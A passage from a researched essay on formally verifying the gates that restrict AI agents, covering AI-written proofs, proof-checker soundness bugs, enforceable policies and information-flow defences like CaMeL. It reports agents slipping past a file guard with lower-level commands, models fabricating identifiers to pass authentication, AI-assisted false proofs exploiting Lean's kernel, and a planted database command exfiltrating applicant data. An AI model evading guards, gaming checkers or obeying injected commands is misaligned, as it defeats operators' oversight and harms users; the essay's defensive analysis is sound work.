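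Later projects in 2026 were much larger. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) verified 16,700 lines of Rust code for SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library, using 237,000 lines of Lean. AI agents wrote proofs on their own, while experts designed and reviewed the specifications. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports fully verifying a production library in 11.4 hours for $466.99 in AI usage fees. This price excludes the work of writing the inputs, which were a description of what each public function must do and a library of trusted mathematical facts.

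Savings in human time are harder to measure. The best figure comes from Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean. It reports that Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Claude to verify a component that checks memory references in Move, a programming language for blockchains. He produced 39,000 lines in 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. That is roughly four to five times faster, but nobody repeated the work without AI to check the estimate, and the proof still needed human ideas at the difficult points.

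Proofs that take little effort also differ greatly in length. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes a verified engine that translates programs into machine code while they run. Its proofs take about 485,000 lines to cover 6,500 lines of C.

| System | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Proof lines per line of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | 8,700 | 200,000 | 23 |
| SymCrypt components | 16,700 | 237,000 | 14 |
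| SafeJIT engine, two types of processor | 6,500 | 485,000 | 75 |

The SafeJIT total covers separate proofs for two types of processor, so the ratio for a single type is 34 or 41, depending on which one. The proof grew fastest when the developers optimised the engine for speed. A gate's developers can avoid much of this extra proof work by writing unoptimised code, because checking a path or a tool name already takes little time.

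At 14 to 41 lines of proof per line of code, a 500-line gate would need about 7,000 to 20,000 lines of proof. The 3,100 lines of trusted system code above seL4 in the earlier comparison would need about 43,000 to 127,000. Both totals are well below what these projects produced, so a team could now reasonably aim to verify the whole software base of a gate on a microkernel, not just the gate.

### AlphaProof Code and the Signal library

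The largest of these efforts is Google DeepMind's verification of the cryptographic code in libsignal, the library behind the messaging app Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) verifies the compiled program for 64-bit Arm processors, so the result does not depend on a compiler translating the source code correctly. A human-guided agent wrote the specifications, and a team of autonomous agents wrote the proofs. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's checker confirmed that it proved the approved specification.

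The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, although a summary attached to DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives only "over three million". According to Tom's Hardware, about 1.2 million lines cover the protocol's mathematics and 5.3 million cover the behaviour of the machine instructions. Most of the proof therefore connects the design to the code that runs, which is what refinement does in the folder-and-tools example.

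The proofs cover how two people's devices set up a conversation and update its keys. They show, among other things, that someone who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages, and that a conversation can become private again after a temporary break-in. The work took four weeks, according to ETV Bharat's news report *AlphaProof Code* (2026).

Those four weeks do not show what another team would need. Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*, drawing on reporting by Wired, notes that DeepMind has not disclosed the cost and benefited from earlier verification work by the Signal Foundation. The proofs also represent low-level cryptographic components by assumptions about how they behave, according to Libnanews' *Signal*. *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats and a US grand jury subpoena* (2026) reports that the proofs do not cover group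 chats, Signal's servers or key generation. It found no independent reproduction by 14 November, four days after the announcement.

### Whether size still matters

A program checks the 6.5 million lines of proof, so nobody needs to read them. The limit is now the amount that people still have to read. In the Signal project, the proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and descriptions of how the processor works, more than twice the length of the seL4 kernel. DeepMind's agents also marked 1% of the code base for human review, which is about 65,000 lines if "code base" refers to the Lean code.

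The researchers spent most of their effort on specifications. Tom's Hardware quotes them as finding that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". Some of that work is reusable. A description of an Arm processor serves for any program that runs on one, and engineers can test it against real chips. But a specification of what the program should do has to be written and reviewed for each program.

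The length of that statement depends on what the proof guarantees. A full description of a program's correct behaviour grows with its features. The abstract specification of seL4 had about 4,900 lines in 2009, more than half as many as the C code. A safety policy can be much shorter, because it only has to specify what must never happen. The policy for the folder-and-tools agent takes three lines in English and perhaps a few dozen in Dafny, and it would stay that short if the gate grew from 500 lines to 5,000. A person can still review all of it, as Anderson wanted, but the reviewer also has to understand its terms, such as what it means for a path to be "inside" a folder.

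If a specification is too strict for the program to satisfy, the proof fails and somebody investigates. A specification that is too weak makes the proof easier, so nothing draws attention to the mistake. The empty condition in the PocketFlow experiment was this kind of mistake. An engineer who spends months proving a condition by hand has many chances to notice that it is trivial, and that safeguard is lost when proofs take little effort.

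Tests can give human reviewers some help. DeepMind's team put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of Signal's code, and ETV Bharat reports that in both cases the system proved the altered version insecure. This shows the specification was strong enough to exclude those two bugs, but not how many others it would miss. A gate's developers could test their specification in a similar way, by removing the gate's checks one at a time and confirming that each removal makes the proof fail.

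It also matters who writes the specification. Xataka reports that Swarat Chaudhuri, who worked on the Signal project, told Wired he does not want AI to generate both the goals and the proofs, which he compared to candidates writing their own exams. In the PocketFlow experiment, AI wrote both the specification and the proof, within a template made by people, and the mistake arose where the template did not fit.

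Code size still matters for the software beneath the gate. The reduced Linux platform from the earlier comparison had about 1.9 million lines. At the ratios measured for SymCrypt and SafeJIT, a proof of it would have roughly 27 to 78 million lines, four to twelve times the length of the Signal proof. A proof that long no longer sounds impossible, although Linux is harder to reason about than cryptographic code because many of its parts run at the same time and share memory. The larger obstacle is that Linux has no complete formal specification. People would have to write and review one before an AI system could begin to prove that Linux satisfies it.

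## What a machine-checked proof still leaves on trust

Suppose a team writes the folder-and-tools gate in Dafny and proves that the gate obeys its policy. The operator still has to trust the policy, Dafny's proof checking, the compiler, the Python runtime, the hardware, and the unverified code that reads the agent's requests and carries out the permitted ones. All of these kinds of component have failed in practice, several in software that its developers had described as verified.

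### Surrounding code and the runtime

de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, presented a striking result from the language he created. A general-purpose AI had translated zlib, a common compression library, into Lean and proved the new version correct: "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." One of the main theorems about the new library, lean-zip, states that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte returns the original. That theorem alone would also hold if both functions returned their input unchanged, so lean-zip's other theorems, about the compression format itself, matter too.

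*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes a test of lean-zip in April 2026. The author removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent would not know the code was verified, then told it to look for bugs. The agent relied mainly on fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of distorted inputs to find crashes. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and executed the code 105,823,818 times. They found no memory errors in the verified code but exposed two faults elsewhere.

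One bug was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program needs. When a program requested an extremely large block of memory, the runtime miscalculated the size, allocated a tiny block and let the program write past its end. The other bug was in lean-zip's archive parser, for which nobody had written any proofs. The parser accepted a file's stated size without checking it, so a 156-byte file with a stated size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

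Unverified code has to parse each request before a gate's verified comparison can run. The agent writes the request, so this code is the part of the gate an attacker has the most control over. The operator also needs a sandbox that blocks everything while the gate is down. Otherwise, an agent that can crash the gate can get past it.

The clean result for the verified code is weaker evidence for the proofs than it looks, because the fuzzers mainly tested for crashes and memory errors, and Lean's type system rules out most memory errors even in code without theorems. In 2011, Yang and colleagues tested for wrong results in CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, using Csmith, a generator of random C programs. *To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!* reports that they found bugs in the compiler's unverified front end and none in its verified optimisation passes.

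*The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reviews nine years of HACL\*, a cryptographic library that Firefox and Linux both use. The library's developers generate about 135,000 lines of C and assembly from verified source code, but the library also needs about 1,800 lines of unverified C. Twice, the developers found mistakes in the specifications. Most of the bugs that Bhargavan describes, however, were found by users in the unverified C, which makes up just over 1% of the library. Some of these were in code that handles byte order on unusual machines.

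### Errors in the specification

Bhargavan wrote that account during a dispute. He is chief research scientist at Cryspen, which develops libcrux, a Rust library that mixes verified and unverified cryptographic code. On 5 February 2026, the security firm Symbolic Software published several vulnerabilities in libcrux and related libraries. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), the firm's paper, lists thirteen in its current version, nine of them in unverified code. One of those nine had caused decryption failures in Signal.

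Bhargavan replied on 12 February that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. He stressed that the guarantees cover only the verified modules, and that users must also trust the compilers, the verification tools and the system libraries.

Symbolic Software responded the same day by reporting three errors in the formal part of libcrux. Two were in the specification of ML-KEM, a standard method, meant to resist quantum computers, for agreeing on a secret key. One formula rounded with the wrong constant, so in one setting it turned 0 into 832 instead of leaving it as 0. Another added two quantities without first converting one into the form of the other. The third error was a false lemma that numbers as large as 4,095 fit in a single binary digit.

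Symbolic Software did not claim that the Rust code was wrong in any of these places. But an attempt to prove correct code against a wrong specification should fail, and somebody should then find the mistake. The firm says the mistakes went unnoticed because the build system accepted the relevant modules by default without checking their proofs, and no automated process in the repository ever turned on the full check. Cryspen's status page nevertheless listed some of these modules as fully verified.

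Bhargavan wrote in his post that Cryspen documents what it has proved, reruns verification whenever the code changes, and had begun to make its documentation more precise. The post came before Symbolic Software published the three errors, so it does not address them. In April, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) extended the criticism to hax, the tool that prepares Cryspen's Rust code for verification.

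Both firms sell security expertise, so neither is neutral, but anyone can check the rounding formula by putting in 0. Bhargavan could be right that nobody had found a bug in code with a completed proof even if Symbolic Software is right that Cryspen counted unchecked proofs as complete. An operator who buys a verified gate can avoid this uncertainty by running every proof from scratch and listing each statement that the checker accepts without proof.

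Published standards contain mistakes too. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, found two in SMT-LIB, the standard input language for automated solvers. One definition has a misplaced parenthesis. Another, read literally, gives different results from z3, a leading solver, on 12,867 inputs.

### Bugs in the proof checker

An AI system that writes a gate's proof stays outside the trusted computing base only if the proof checker rejects every invalid proof. Lean relies on a small kernel for this check. In July 2026, people found ways to make that kernel accept false statements, a fault known as a soundness bug. A single such bug undermines every guarantee, because any statement can be proved from a contradiction, including that a gate is safe.

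The Lean project fixed the first of these bugs on 22 July and credited the discovery to Patrick Hulin, who had help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). An attacker could exploit the bug only by running hostile code in the same process as the kernel, and such code could already fake a proof in cruder ways. The bug did not affect people who used Comparator, the tool Lean recommends for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

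A more serious bug came to light three days later. Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof, produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. The false proof relied on an unusual kind of definition, one part of which the kernel did not check. Lean's developers confirmed that an attacker could exploit this bug even against someone using Comparator. According to de Moura's account, quoted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers pushed a fix one hour after Kiran Gopinathan reported the cause.

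The false proof also passed nanoda, an independently written checker, by exploiting an unrelated bug there. Nanoda's developers had already fixed that bug, but the test used a week-old version. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda bug report.

A second checker still makes an attack harder. If, for illustration, each of two checkers has a 5% chance of containing a usable bug, and the bugs are independent, the chance that both do is 0.25%. Even then, the attacker must build one proof that exploits both bugs. The benefit disappears if the checkers share code. According to Lean's own site, another checker, lean4lean, derives from the official kernel and probably shares some of its bugs. De Moura confirmed that lean4lean had the bug behind the Collatz proof.

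Lean's 10 August release lists five fixes for soundness problems, including the two from July. Two of the five problems affected Comparator users. People have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out.

People who write proofs in good faith are unlikely to trigger such bugs. The faulty definition in the Collatz proof had to go straight to the kernel, because Lean's ordinary front end would have rejected it. Operators can also recheck old proofs with a repaired kernel, as Brossard recommends in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (2026). The risk is greater when an AI system writes the proof and its training rewards it for getting proofs accepted. Brossard quotes de Moura as saying that AIs are "really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels".

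*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a $256 bet between two practitioners on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-generated proof of an apparently significant result will pass Comparator and withstand at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean programmers. Both expect more soundness bugs. Max, who is betting that such a proof will appear, argues that models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for passing a check, consistently learn to cheat. Thomas, who writes and reviews code that extends Lean, thinks such exploits tend to be brittle and that the community has many ways to inspect a suspicious proof. His argument is less reassuring for a gate whose operator accepts the checker's verdict automatically, because no one would inspect the proof.

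### Compilers and hardware

Even with a sound kernel, a compiled program can differ from the one in the proof. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a Lean function that copies part of a text. By its logical definition, the function returns nothing when the requested position is far beyond the end of the text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Lean has an optional shortcut that settles a claim by running compiled code. Trail of Bits used it to derive a contradiction from this mismatch and then "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

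The kernel was not at fault, and Lean listed the shortcut among the proof's assumptions. But serious projects use such shortcuts too. Philipp notes that the SymCrypt proofs of Ho, Fournet and colleagues depend partly on compiled code, so their trusted computing base includes Lean's compiler.

A mismatch like this could affect a gate even if its proof avoids the shortcut. To check whether a path starts with a folder's name, a program may have to copy part of the path. The proof would describe the logical definition of the copy operation, but the deployed gate would run the compiled version. This particular mismatch occurred only at a position far beyond the length of any real path, so it probably would not have affected a path check. The proof of seL4 deals with the problem more thoroughly because it extends to the compiled machine code.

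Engineers still have to assume that the chip executes machine code as described. In Rowhammer, a well-known attack on that assumption, a program repeatedly reads the same rows of memory until electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring rows. An agent on the same machine as its gate could in principle use this to change an entry in the gate's list of tools, without either program writing to that part of memory. Processors can also leak secrets through their timing and internal state. Bhargavan says in *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography* that proofs about source code do not prevent such attacks, or leaks introduced by the compiler. Running the gate on a separate machine removes most of the agent's opportunities for these attacks.

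### Small checkers for large solvers

Dafny and Verus, a similar verifier for Rust programs, rely on a much larger program than Lean's kernel. They translate the question of whether a program can ever break its specification into formulas and pass these to an automated solver, usually z3. If the solver finds values that satisfy a formula, anyone can test them and see the violation, but if it reports "unsatisfiable", meaning that no such values exist, there is nothing to inspect. According to Philipp, researchers have found dozens of soundness bugs in z3.

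The remedy is to make the solver write down its reasoning in a certificate that a small program can check. Philipp gives an example with two statements, *x* and *y*, each either true or false, and four conditions:

1. *x* is true or *y* is true.
2. *x* is true or *y* is false.
3. *x* is false or *y* is true.
4. *x* is false or *y* is false.

No choice of *x* and *y* meets all four conditions, and a certificate can show this in two steps. The first step concludes that *x* is true and cites conditions 1 and 2. If *x* were false, condition 1 would require *y* to be true, and condition 2 would then fail. The second step cites this result and conditions 3 and 4. Since *x* is true, condition 3 requires *y* to be true, and condition 4 then fails.

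A solver may need hours to find the steps of a proof for a large problem, but the checker only has to follow the citations from each step to earlier steps. Engineers can therefore keep the checker small enough to verify. A verified checker will reject the certificate for a wrong answer, so a solver's mistake cannot produce a false guarantee.

Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, applied this method to Verus. AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs, and a person reviewed only the specifications. For most types of certificate, the agents built two checkers with different tools. One of each pair was verified with Verus and so depended on z3. To remove that dependence, Philipp had the finished checkers check z3's answers about their own code.

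The checkers certified all 3,726 solver queries from 20 software packages. Certification took about 22 minutes on a laptop, roughly as long as the original verification. However, all the queries came from the project's own code, about 95% from its three Verus-verified checkers and the rest from small example programs. The experiment shows that the method can work, but not how much of other people's code it would cover.

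Testing also revealed defects in three existing proof checkers and five solvers. One checker, drat-trim, read numbers with a leading zero as octal, so 010 meant 8, and it accepted a "proof" that a solvable problem had no solution. The solver Sundance ignored commands that withdraw earlier assumptions, so it produced a valid proof of the wrong problem. A checker can catch this kind of error only if it reads the original problem itself and compares the certificate with it. None of the solver defects affected the 3,726 queries.

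### Safeguards around the proof process

Philipp then planted faults to see whether the project's safeguards would stop them. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate. The ordinary tools that enforced the rules of the process had six gaps:

- A guard stopped agents from changing approved specifications with a file editor, but not with shell commands.
- A scanner for disabled proofs missed one in a file with an unfamiliar extension.
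- The same scanner missed another that ran over two lines.
- Tests that checked nothing passed, much like the empty condition in the PocketFlow experiment.
- No rule required anyone to run the tool that compares Verus's formulas with the questions it meant to ask.
- An altered output function could print "verified" for a rejected proof.

After repairs, the safeguards stopped all the planted faults. But the repairs targeted those particular faults, so the retest provides little evidence that the safeguards would stop new ones. The guards also ran under the same user account as the agents, and Philipp acknowledges that an agent could still change protected files through a programming language such as Python. During a routine cleanup, a guard blocked one agent, which then tried a lower-level command that the guard did not cover. A separate permission system stopped it. By Anderson's standard,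 these guards are not tamper-proof, and a team that lets AI agents build its gate would need to enforce such rules where the agents cannot alter them.

The agents' own tests were not a reliable safeguard either. A reviewer made 18 deliberate changes to one trusted parser, and 15 of them passed the agents' original tests. Three of those 15 could have led to false guarantees. The agents added 101 tests, which now catch all 18 changes. Most of Philipp's reviewers were copies of the same AI model as the programmers, so the reviewers and programmers may miss the same errors.

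### How much trust remains

Philipp lists the code from the project that people still have to trust:

| Trusted part | Lines |
|---|---|
| Specifications | 2,546 |
| Copies of the specifications for Verus | 2,538 |
| Parsers and supporting programs | 7,308 |
| Code that handles input and output | 1,150 |
| Tools that enforce the process | 1,357 |
| Total | 14,899 |

The trusted part is roughly a ninth the size of the 132,000 or so lines of Isabelle and Rust that the agents wrote. A person has to review only the first two rows, about 5,100 lines. But the trusted total leaves out the Isabelle kernel, the compilers, the Verus front end, the operating system and the hardware, which together are far larger. Philipp knows of three soundness bugs in the Verus front end alone. These bugs do not undermine the project's certificates, because a checker that does not depend on Verus also accepts each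 certificate.

The faults people found in lean-zip, HACL\* and CompCert lay mostly or entirely outside the proved code. This is partly true by definition, since code with valid proofs of the right properties cannot violate them. In practice, this helps testers decide where to look. A proof moves trust from the gate's code to its policy, its request parser and the platform beneath it. This usually leaves much less for people to examine, but some of what remains, such as the compiler and the processor, is too large for an operator to check. The approach also requires a rule that people can state precisely, which they can do for the folder rule but not, so far, for the weapons rule.

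## Which safety rules a small checker can enforce

A gate checks an agent's actions one at a time and can only allow or refuse each one, which limits the rules it can enforce, however well it is written. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out the limits for any monitor that sees only a program's steps and can only stop the program. Reference monitors, firewalls and most operating-system protections are of this kind.

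Schneider treated each run of a program as a sequence of steps and showed that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

1. Each run passes or fails by itself, without comparison with other runs.
2. If the run so far fails, nothing later can redeem it. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't let a failing run continue in the hope that it will come right.
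3. Every run that fails does so after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call a rule that meets all three a safety property. A program violates such a rule at a definite point, and the monitor stops the program just before it. One of Schneider's examples is the rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. The monitor needs a single bit of memory, which changes from 0 to 1 when the program reads a file. The monitor allows everything until the bit is 1, then stops the program at its first attempt to send.

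The rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment fails the second condition. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses this example in extending Schneider's result to AI agents. Just after a payment, the run violates the rule, but a later confirmation would fix that. A gate cannot reverse a completed payment, and if it blocks the payment, it also blocks agents that would have confirmed. The operator can instead adopt a stricter rule that a gate can enforce, requiring the agent to confirm each payment before making another.

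Rules about information flow fail the first condition. Suppose an agent knows a secret number and answers a stranger's question with "yes". This leaks information if the agent would have answered differently had the number been different, which a monitor can't determine from one run. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) applies the same limit to agent guardrails and finds that they can't enforce some rules about the purpose for which an agent uses data. Monitors meant to prevent leaks enforce a stricter rule instead, such as the ban on sending after reading, so they also block harmless messages.

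Schneider's conditions concern when a violation happens, but the monitor also has to detect it, so a program must be able to compute each test that the monitor applies to a step. The weapons rule can meet all three conditions, because sending a harmful answer is a definite event in a single run, but nobody can write down the test for whether an answer is harmful.

### Twelve rules sorted

Ray's running example is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money. Its rules cap the payments to each recipient, stop all messages once the user revokes access, and forbid emailing personal data to unapproved people. The table lists these three rules, the example agent's two rules, and some others.

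| Rule | Kind | Can a small gate enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read files in one folder, call three listed tools, and do nothing else | Boundary | Yes |
| Do not help anyone with weapons | Content | No |
| Take at most 50 steps | Boundary | Yes, with a counter |
| Pay no recipient more than $500 a day | Boundary | Yes, with running totals and a trusted clock |
| Send nothing after the user revokes access | Boundary | Yes, by remembering one fact |
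| Connect only to approved internet addresses | Boundary | Yes |
| Never change the monitor's settings | Boundary | Yes |
| Eventually confirm every payment | Boundary | No, but it can block the next payment |
| Report to the operator every hour | Boundary | No, but it can block all other actions when a report is late |
| Email no personal data to unapproved recipients | Both | It can check the recipient but not whether the text is personal data |
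| Do not deceive the user | Content | No |
| State only what is true | Content | No |

A short program can enforce the daily cap. The gate keeps one total for each recipient and day, adds the amount of each proposed transfer, and refuses the transfer if the new total would exceed $500. The clock has to be trusted because an agent that could change the date could reset the totals.

Simple rules of this kind are also easier to check for mistakes. Operators would want a tool that warns them when a set of rules forbids nothing, like the empty condition in the PocketFlow experiment. Ray proves that such a tool is possible for a policy language in which counters only go up and the gate compares them only with fixed limits. If the language allows two counters that can also go down, no tool can give the right answer for every set of rules.

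### Effects outside the monitored channel

The ban on sending after reading prevents leaks only if the monitor recognises every way of sending a message. Schneider warns that some of these may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". Claude Code mistakenly exempted `ping` because nobody had counted looking up a web address as sending. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed another gap that had let a model in training reach the live internet through a misconfigured address-lookup system, according to Business Today.

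A proof about a gate does not cover such effects, because the proof's model does not include them. Complete mediation is therefore a claim about the whole installation, and somebody has to establish it separately, usually by removing every other route out of the sandbox.

A monitor's position determines which effects it can observe. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) places its monitor where the agent calls tools, so operators can write rules about things such as which model call produced a message or whether somebody approved an action. But if a permitted tool runs a script, this monitor observes the tool call and not the files the script opens. A monitor in the operating system can detect that the files were opened, but not whether somebody approved the action.

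A gate can also receive false information about an action it checks. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes tests in which models made up user identifiers to get past authentication checks and found other unsafe routes after a direct violation was blocked. A gate that checks an identifier should get it from the login system, which the agent can't influence.

### A narrow interface or a useful agent

Moon and Varshney's verified gate has four action types. Each type takes arguments with definite meanings, such as a file path, so the proof can cover which files the agent reads. If a developer adds a fifth action that runs any command the agent writes, the developer can still prove that every command goes through the gate. But a command can read any file, delete a folder or start another program, and no checker can predict the effects of every possible command. Moon and Varshney write that a general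 shell "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive", meaning that the agent is then limited only by whatever limits the shell.

A list of permitted commands gives only limited protection, because a permitted command may also do things the operator wants to prevent. The Unix command `find`, for example, searches for files but can also delete them and run other programs. The operator can instead put the shell in a sandbox and let the operating system enforce the folder rule, but the agent can then use its own programs to attack the kernel directly.

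Developers accept these problems because general computer use requires so many different actions. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) compared plans that a model wrote in advance for computer use with plans for AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as email and banking. The computer-use plans averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches with the paper's optimised planner, versus 4.9 and 3.7 on AgentDojo.

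Policies can also become long. The one that *Tether* (2026) used in its experiments had 24 rules, seven of them just to protect secrets, plus many lists of permitted items and exempted paths. *Tether* found that writing a realistic policy can be tedious and error-prone, so it asks a language model either to prove in Lean that the policy has the intended effect or to find a sequence of actions that defeats it.

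*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) argues that a narrow interface is worth the loss of flexibility. In its design, the model can only propose actions from a finite list, and ordinary code decides whether to carry them out. Bhattarai and Vu respond to the objection that this is too restrictive by arguing that every useful deployment constrains its agent somehow, and that constraints that exist only in a model's training fail under attack. A deployer can add any action with a legitimate use except free-form execution, which is a large exception because coding agents do much of their work by running commands. Bhattarai and Vu propose that a design should lose less than 10% of task success, but they do not measure whether theirs does.

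### What information-flow rules cost

An operator may want a less drastic rule than a ban on sending after reading, such as letting the agent send a file's contents only to people entitled to see them. Information-flow control enforces such a rule by labeling data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label. A gate checks the labels before each action.

CaMeL, a 2025 Google DeepMind design, combines a similar kind of tracking with two language models. Suppose a user asks for some meeting notes to be summarised and sent to a colleague. A privileged model, which sees only the request, writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and sends the result. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the operator's rules before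 each tool call. Instructions planted in the notes can corrupt the summary, but they can't add a step to the program.

The program exists before anything runs, so a checker can also analyse it in advance, which Schneider's monitors cannot do. *CaMeLoT* (2026) uses this analysis to extend CaMeL to rules about what must eventually happen, such as the payment confirmation.

Complete mediation matters here too. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents that each used CaMeL. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, had it summarised, and pasted the summary into an instruction telling a third agent to send it to a colleague. An attacker had planted a command in the database. The third agent's privileged model treated the whole instruction as coming from its user, so the agent followed the planted command and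 also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. The messages between agents were an unsecured channel. Passing the data separately from the instruction secured it, and no attack in the paper's tests then succeeded.

Models complete fewer tasks with CaMeL, even when it enforces no rules about data. When Peters-Gill and colleagues tried it with five models on 112 multi-step professional tasks, the success rate fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code to handle each tool's output before seeing any of it.

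The losses are larger when the rules are on. *Kairos* reports that CaMeL completed 40.4% of harmless AgentDojo tasks, compared with 87.0% for an undefended agent. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 29 of 97 such tasks and SecureClaw completed 59. Both papers present rival designs, so their developers had little incentive to maximize CaMeL's performance. But *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) reports a similar loss for its own design. Turning on its information-flow rules lowered the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0% and reduced successful attacks to zero.

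SPA lost most of these tasks because its rules reject plans in which untrusted information determines a sensitive action, and many ordinary tasks require such plans. For example, an agent that pays an invoice usually has to take the account number from the invoice.

CaMeL also leaves some tasks unfinished because the model fails to write the well-formed program that CaMeL needs. *MetaPermit* (2026) counted 5,581 attacked runs in which CaMeL stayed secure but did not finish the user's task. In 4,706 of them, the agent made at most two tool calls and then stopped with a message. These runs used one model, MiniMax-M2.7, which often failed to write a valid program. An attack success rate of zero therefore means little without the share of completed tasks.

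Information-flow rules may reduce usefulness less in newer designs. *APPA* (2026) completed 64.2% to 91% of tasks, with no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports near-perfect security with no loss of usefulness. In both cases the developers tested their own design, and other teams have yet to confirm the results.

One drawback of labels is that they spread. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of agents with memory, without language models. Once an agent had handled sensitive data, everything it did afterwards counted as sensitive. Letting agents communicate directly reduced the spread, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them, but no arrangement prevented it. Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a way to remove labels. Deciding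 that a summary no longer reveals anything confidential requires judging what it means, so a boundary rule can come to depend on a judgement about content.

Labels also can't stop some attacks. If a user asks an agent to read a document and pay whatever it requests, an attacker who alters the document can get paid without making the agent depart from its plan. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that four independent systems failed on much the same few cases, and interprets these as the "semantic limit of information-flow defences".

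### Why content rules resist specification

Engineers can specify the folder rule because it refers only to things they built. The operating system defines what a file is and which folder contains it. A content rule refers to concepts that nobody designed in this way.

Consider what a formal version of "Does this text give real help with a weapon?" would need. It could define "weapon" by a list, though the list would omit new weapons and include substances with ordinary uses. "Real help" is harder, because it compares what would happen with and without the text:

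*help = chance that the reader succeeds with the text − chance that the reader succeeds without it*

The gate would block a text if the difference between these two chances exceeded some threshold. The first chance depends on whether the instructions work, which may take a laboratory experiment to find out. Both depend on the reader's training, equipment and other sources of information, none of which the gate can observe. The same paragraph might teach a beginner a great deal and a specialist nothing. It might also be useful only when combined with an answer from another conversation.

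A rule that blocks any text containing one of 500 listed phrases is easy to define, and proving that the gate enforces it would be straightforward. But the gate would block a history of chemical warfare and pass a chemical weapon recipe written in code words, so the proof would not show that the gate separates dangerous text from harmless text.

Much simpler concepts raise the same problem. A colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels consists of about 3.1 million numbers. A formal definition of "this image shows a dog" would have to map those numbers to the right answer, and nobody knows how to write one by hand. The best available functions are trained neural networks. An engineer could use a network's formula as the specification, but it would be far too long to understand, and adopting it would mean trusting the network. A proof that the network meets this specification would only show that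 the network matches its own formula. Researchers can prove narrower statements about a classifier, for instance that tiny changes to an input don't change its classification, but these are substitutes for the rule people care about.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers think formal guarantees can nevertheless cover much of AI safety. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues for building powerful AI systems that provably satisfy requirements specified by people. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification within that model. This is more ambitious than a gate because the guarantee covers an action's effects on the world as well as the action itself.

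Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that formal proofs can give strong guarantees about the real world. A proof about a model of the world applies to the world only as far as the model is accurate. Engineers have good models of some machines, but nobody has a comparable model of a human body, let alone a society.

Supporters can reply that preventing the worst outcomes requires only coarse rules, for example that programs should not read outside their own memory and robots should not collide with people. Engineers can reuse such specifications in many systems and refine them in simulations. A DNA-synthesis machine can enforce a boundary rule by refusing every order that lacks an authorised signature, whatever an AI system has written, so nobody has to define a dangerous text.

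Sceptics can answer that some apparently coarse rules depend on content rules. A ban on exposing private information needs a definition of private information, and Ray relies on a fallible judge even for the narrower question of whether an email contains personal data. Signatures also protect only the machines that require them, so someone who gets dangerous advice from a model may be able to act on it with ordinary equipment.

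The supporters' case is now stronger for rules that people can specify. According to Moon and Varshney, Dalrymple and colleagues identified the labour of formal modelling and proof as a missing piece. AI systems have since taken over much of that labour for software, as the Signal project showed. Making proofs easier doesn't help with the weapons rule, because neither side has a usable specification for it.

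Bhattarai and Vu support strict gates but accept this limit. They distinguish authorisation security, which means an agent can't take forbidden actions, from overall safety, which also covers harm done through permitted actions. Their gate can guarantee that an agent emails only approved people, but a permitted email can still contain harmful text.

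## Whether a learned classifier can be formally verified

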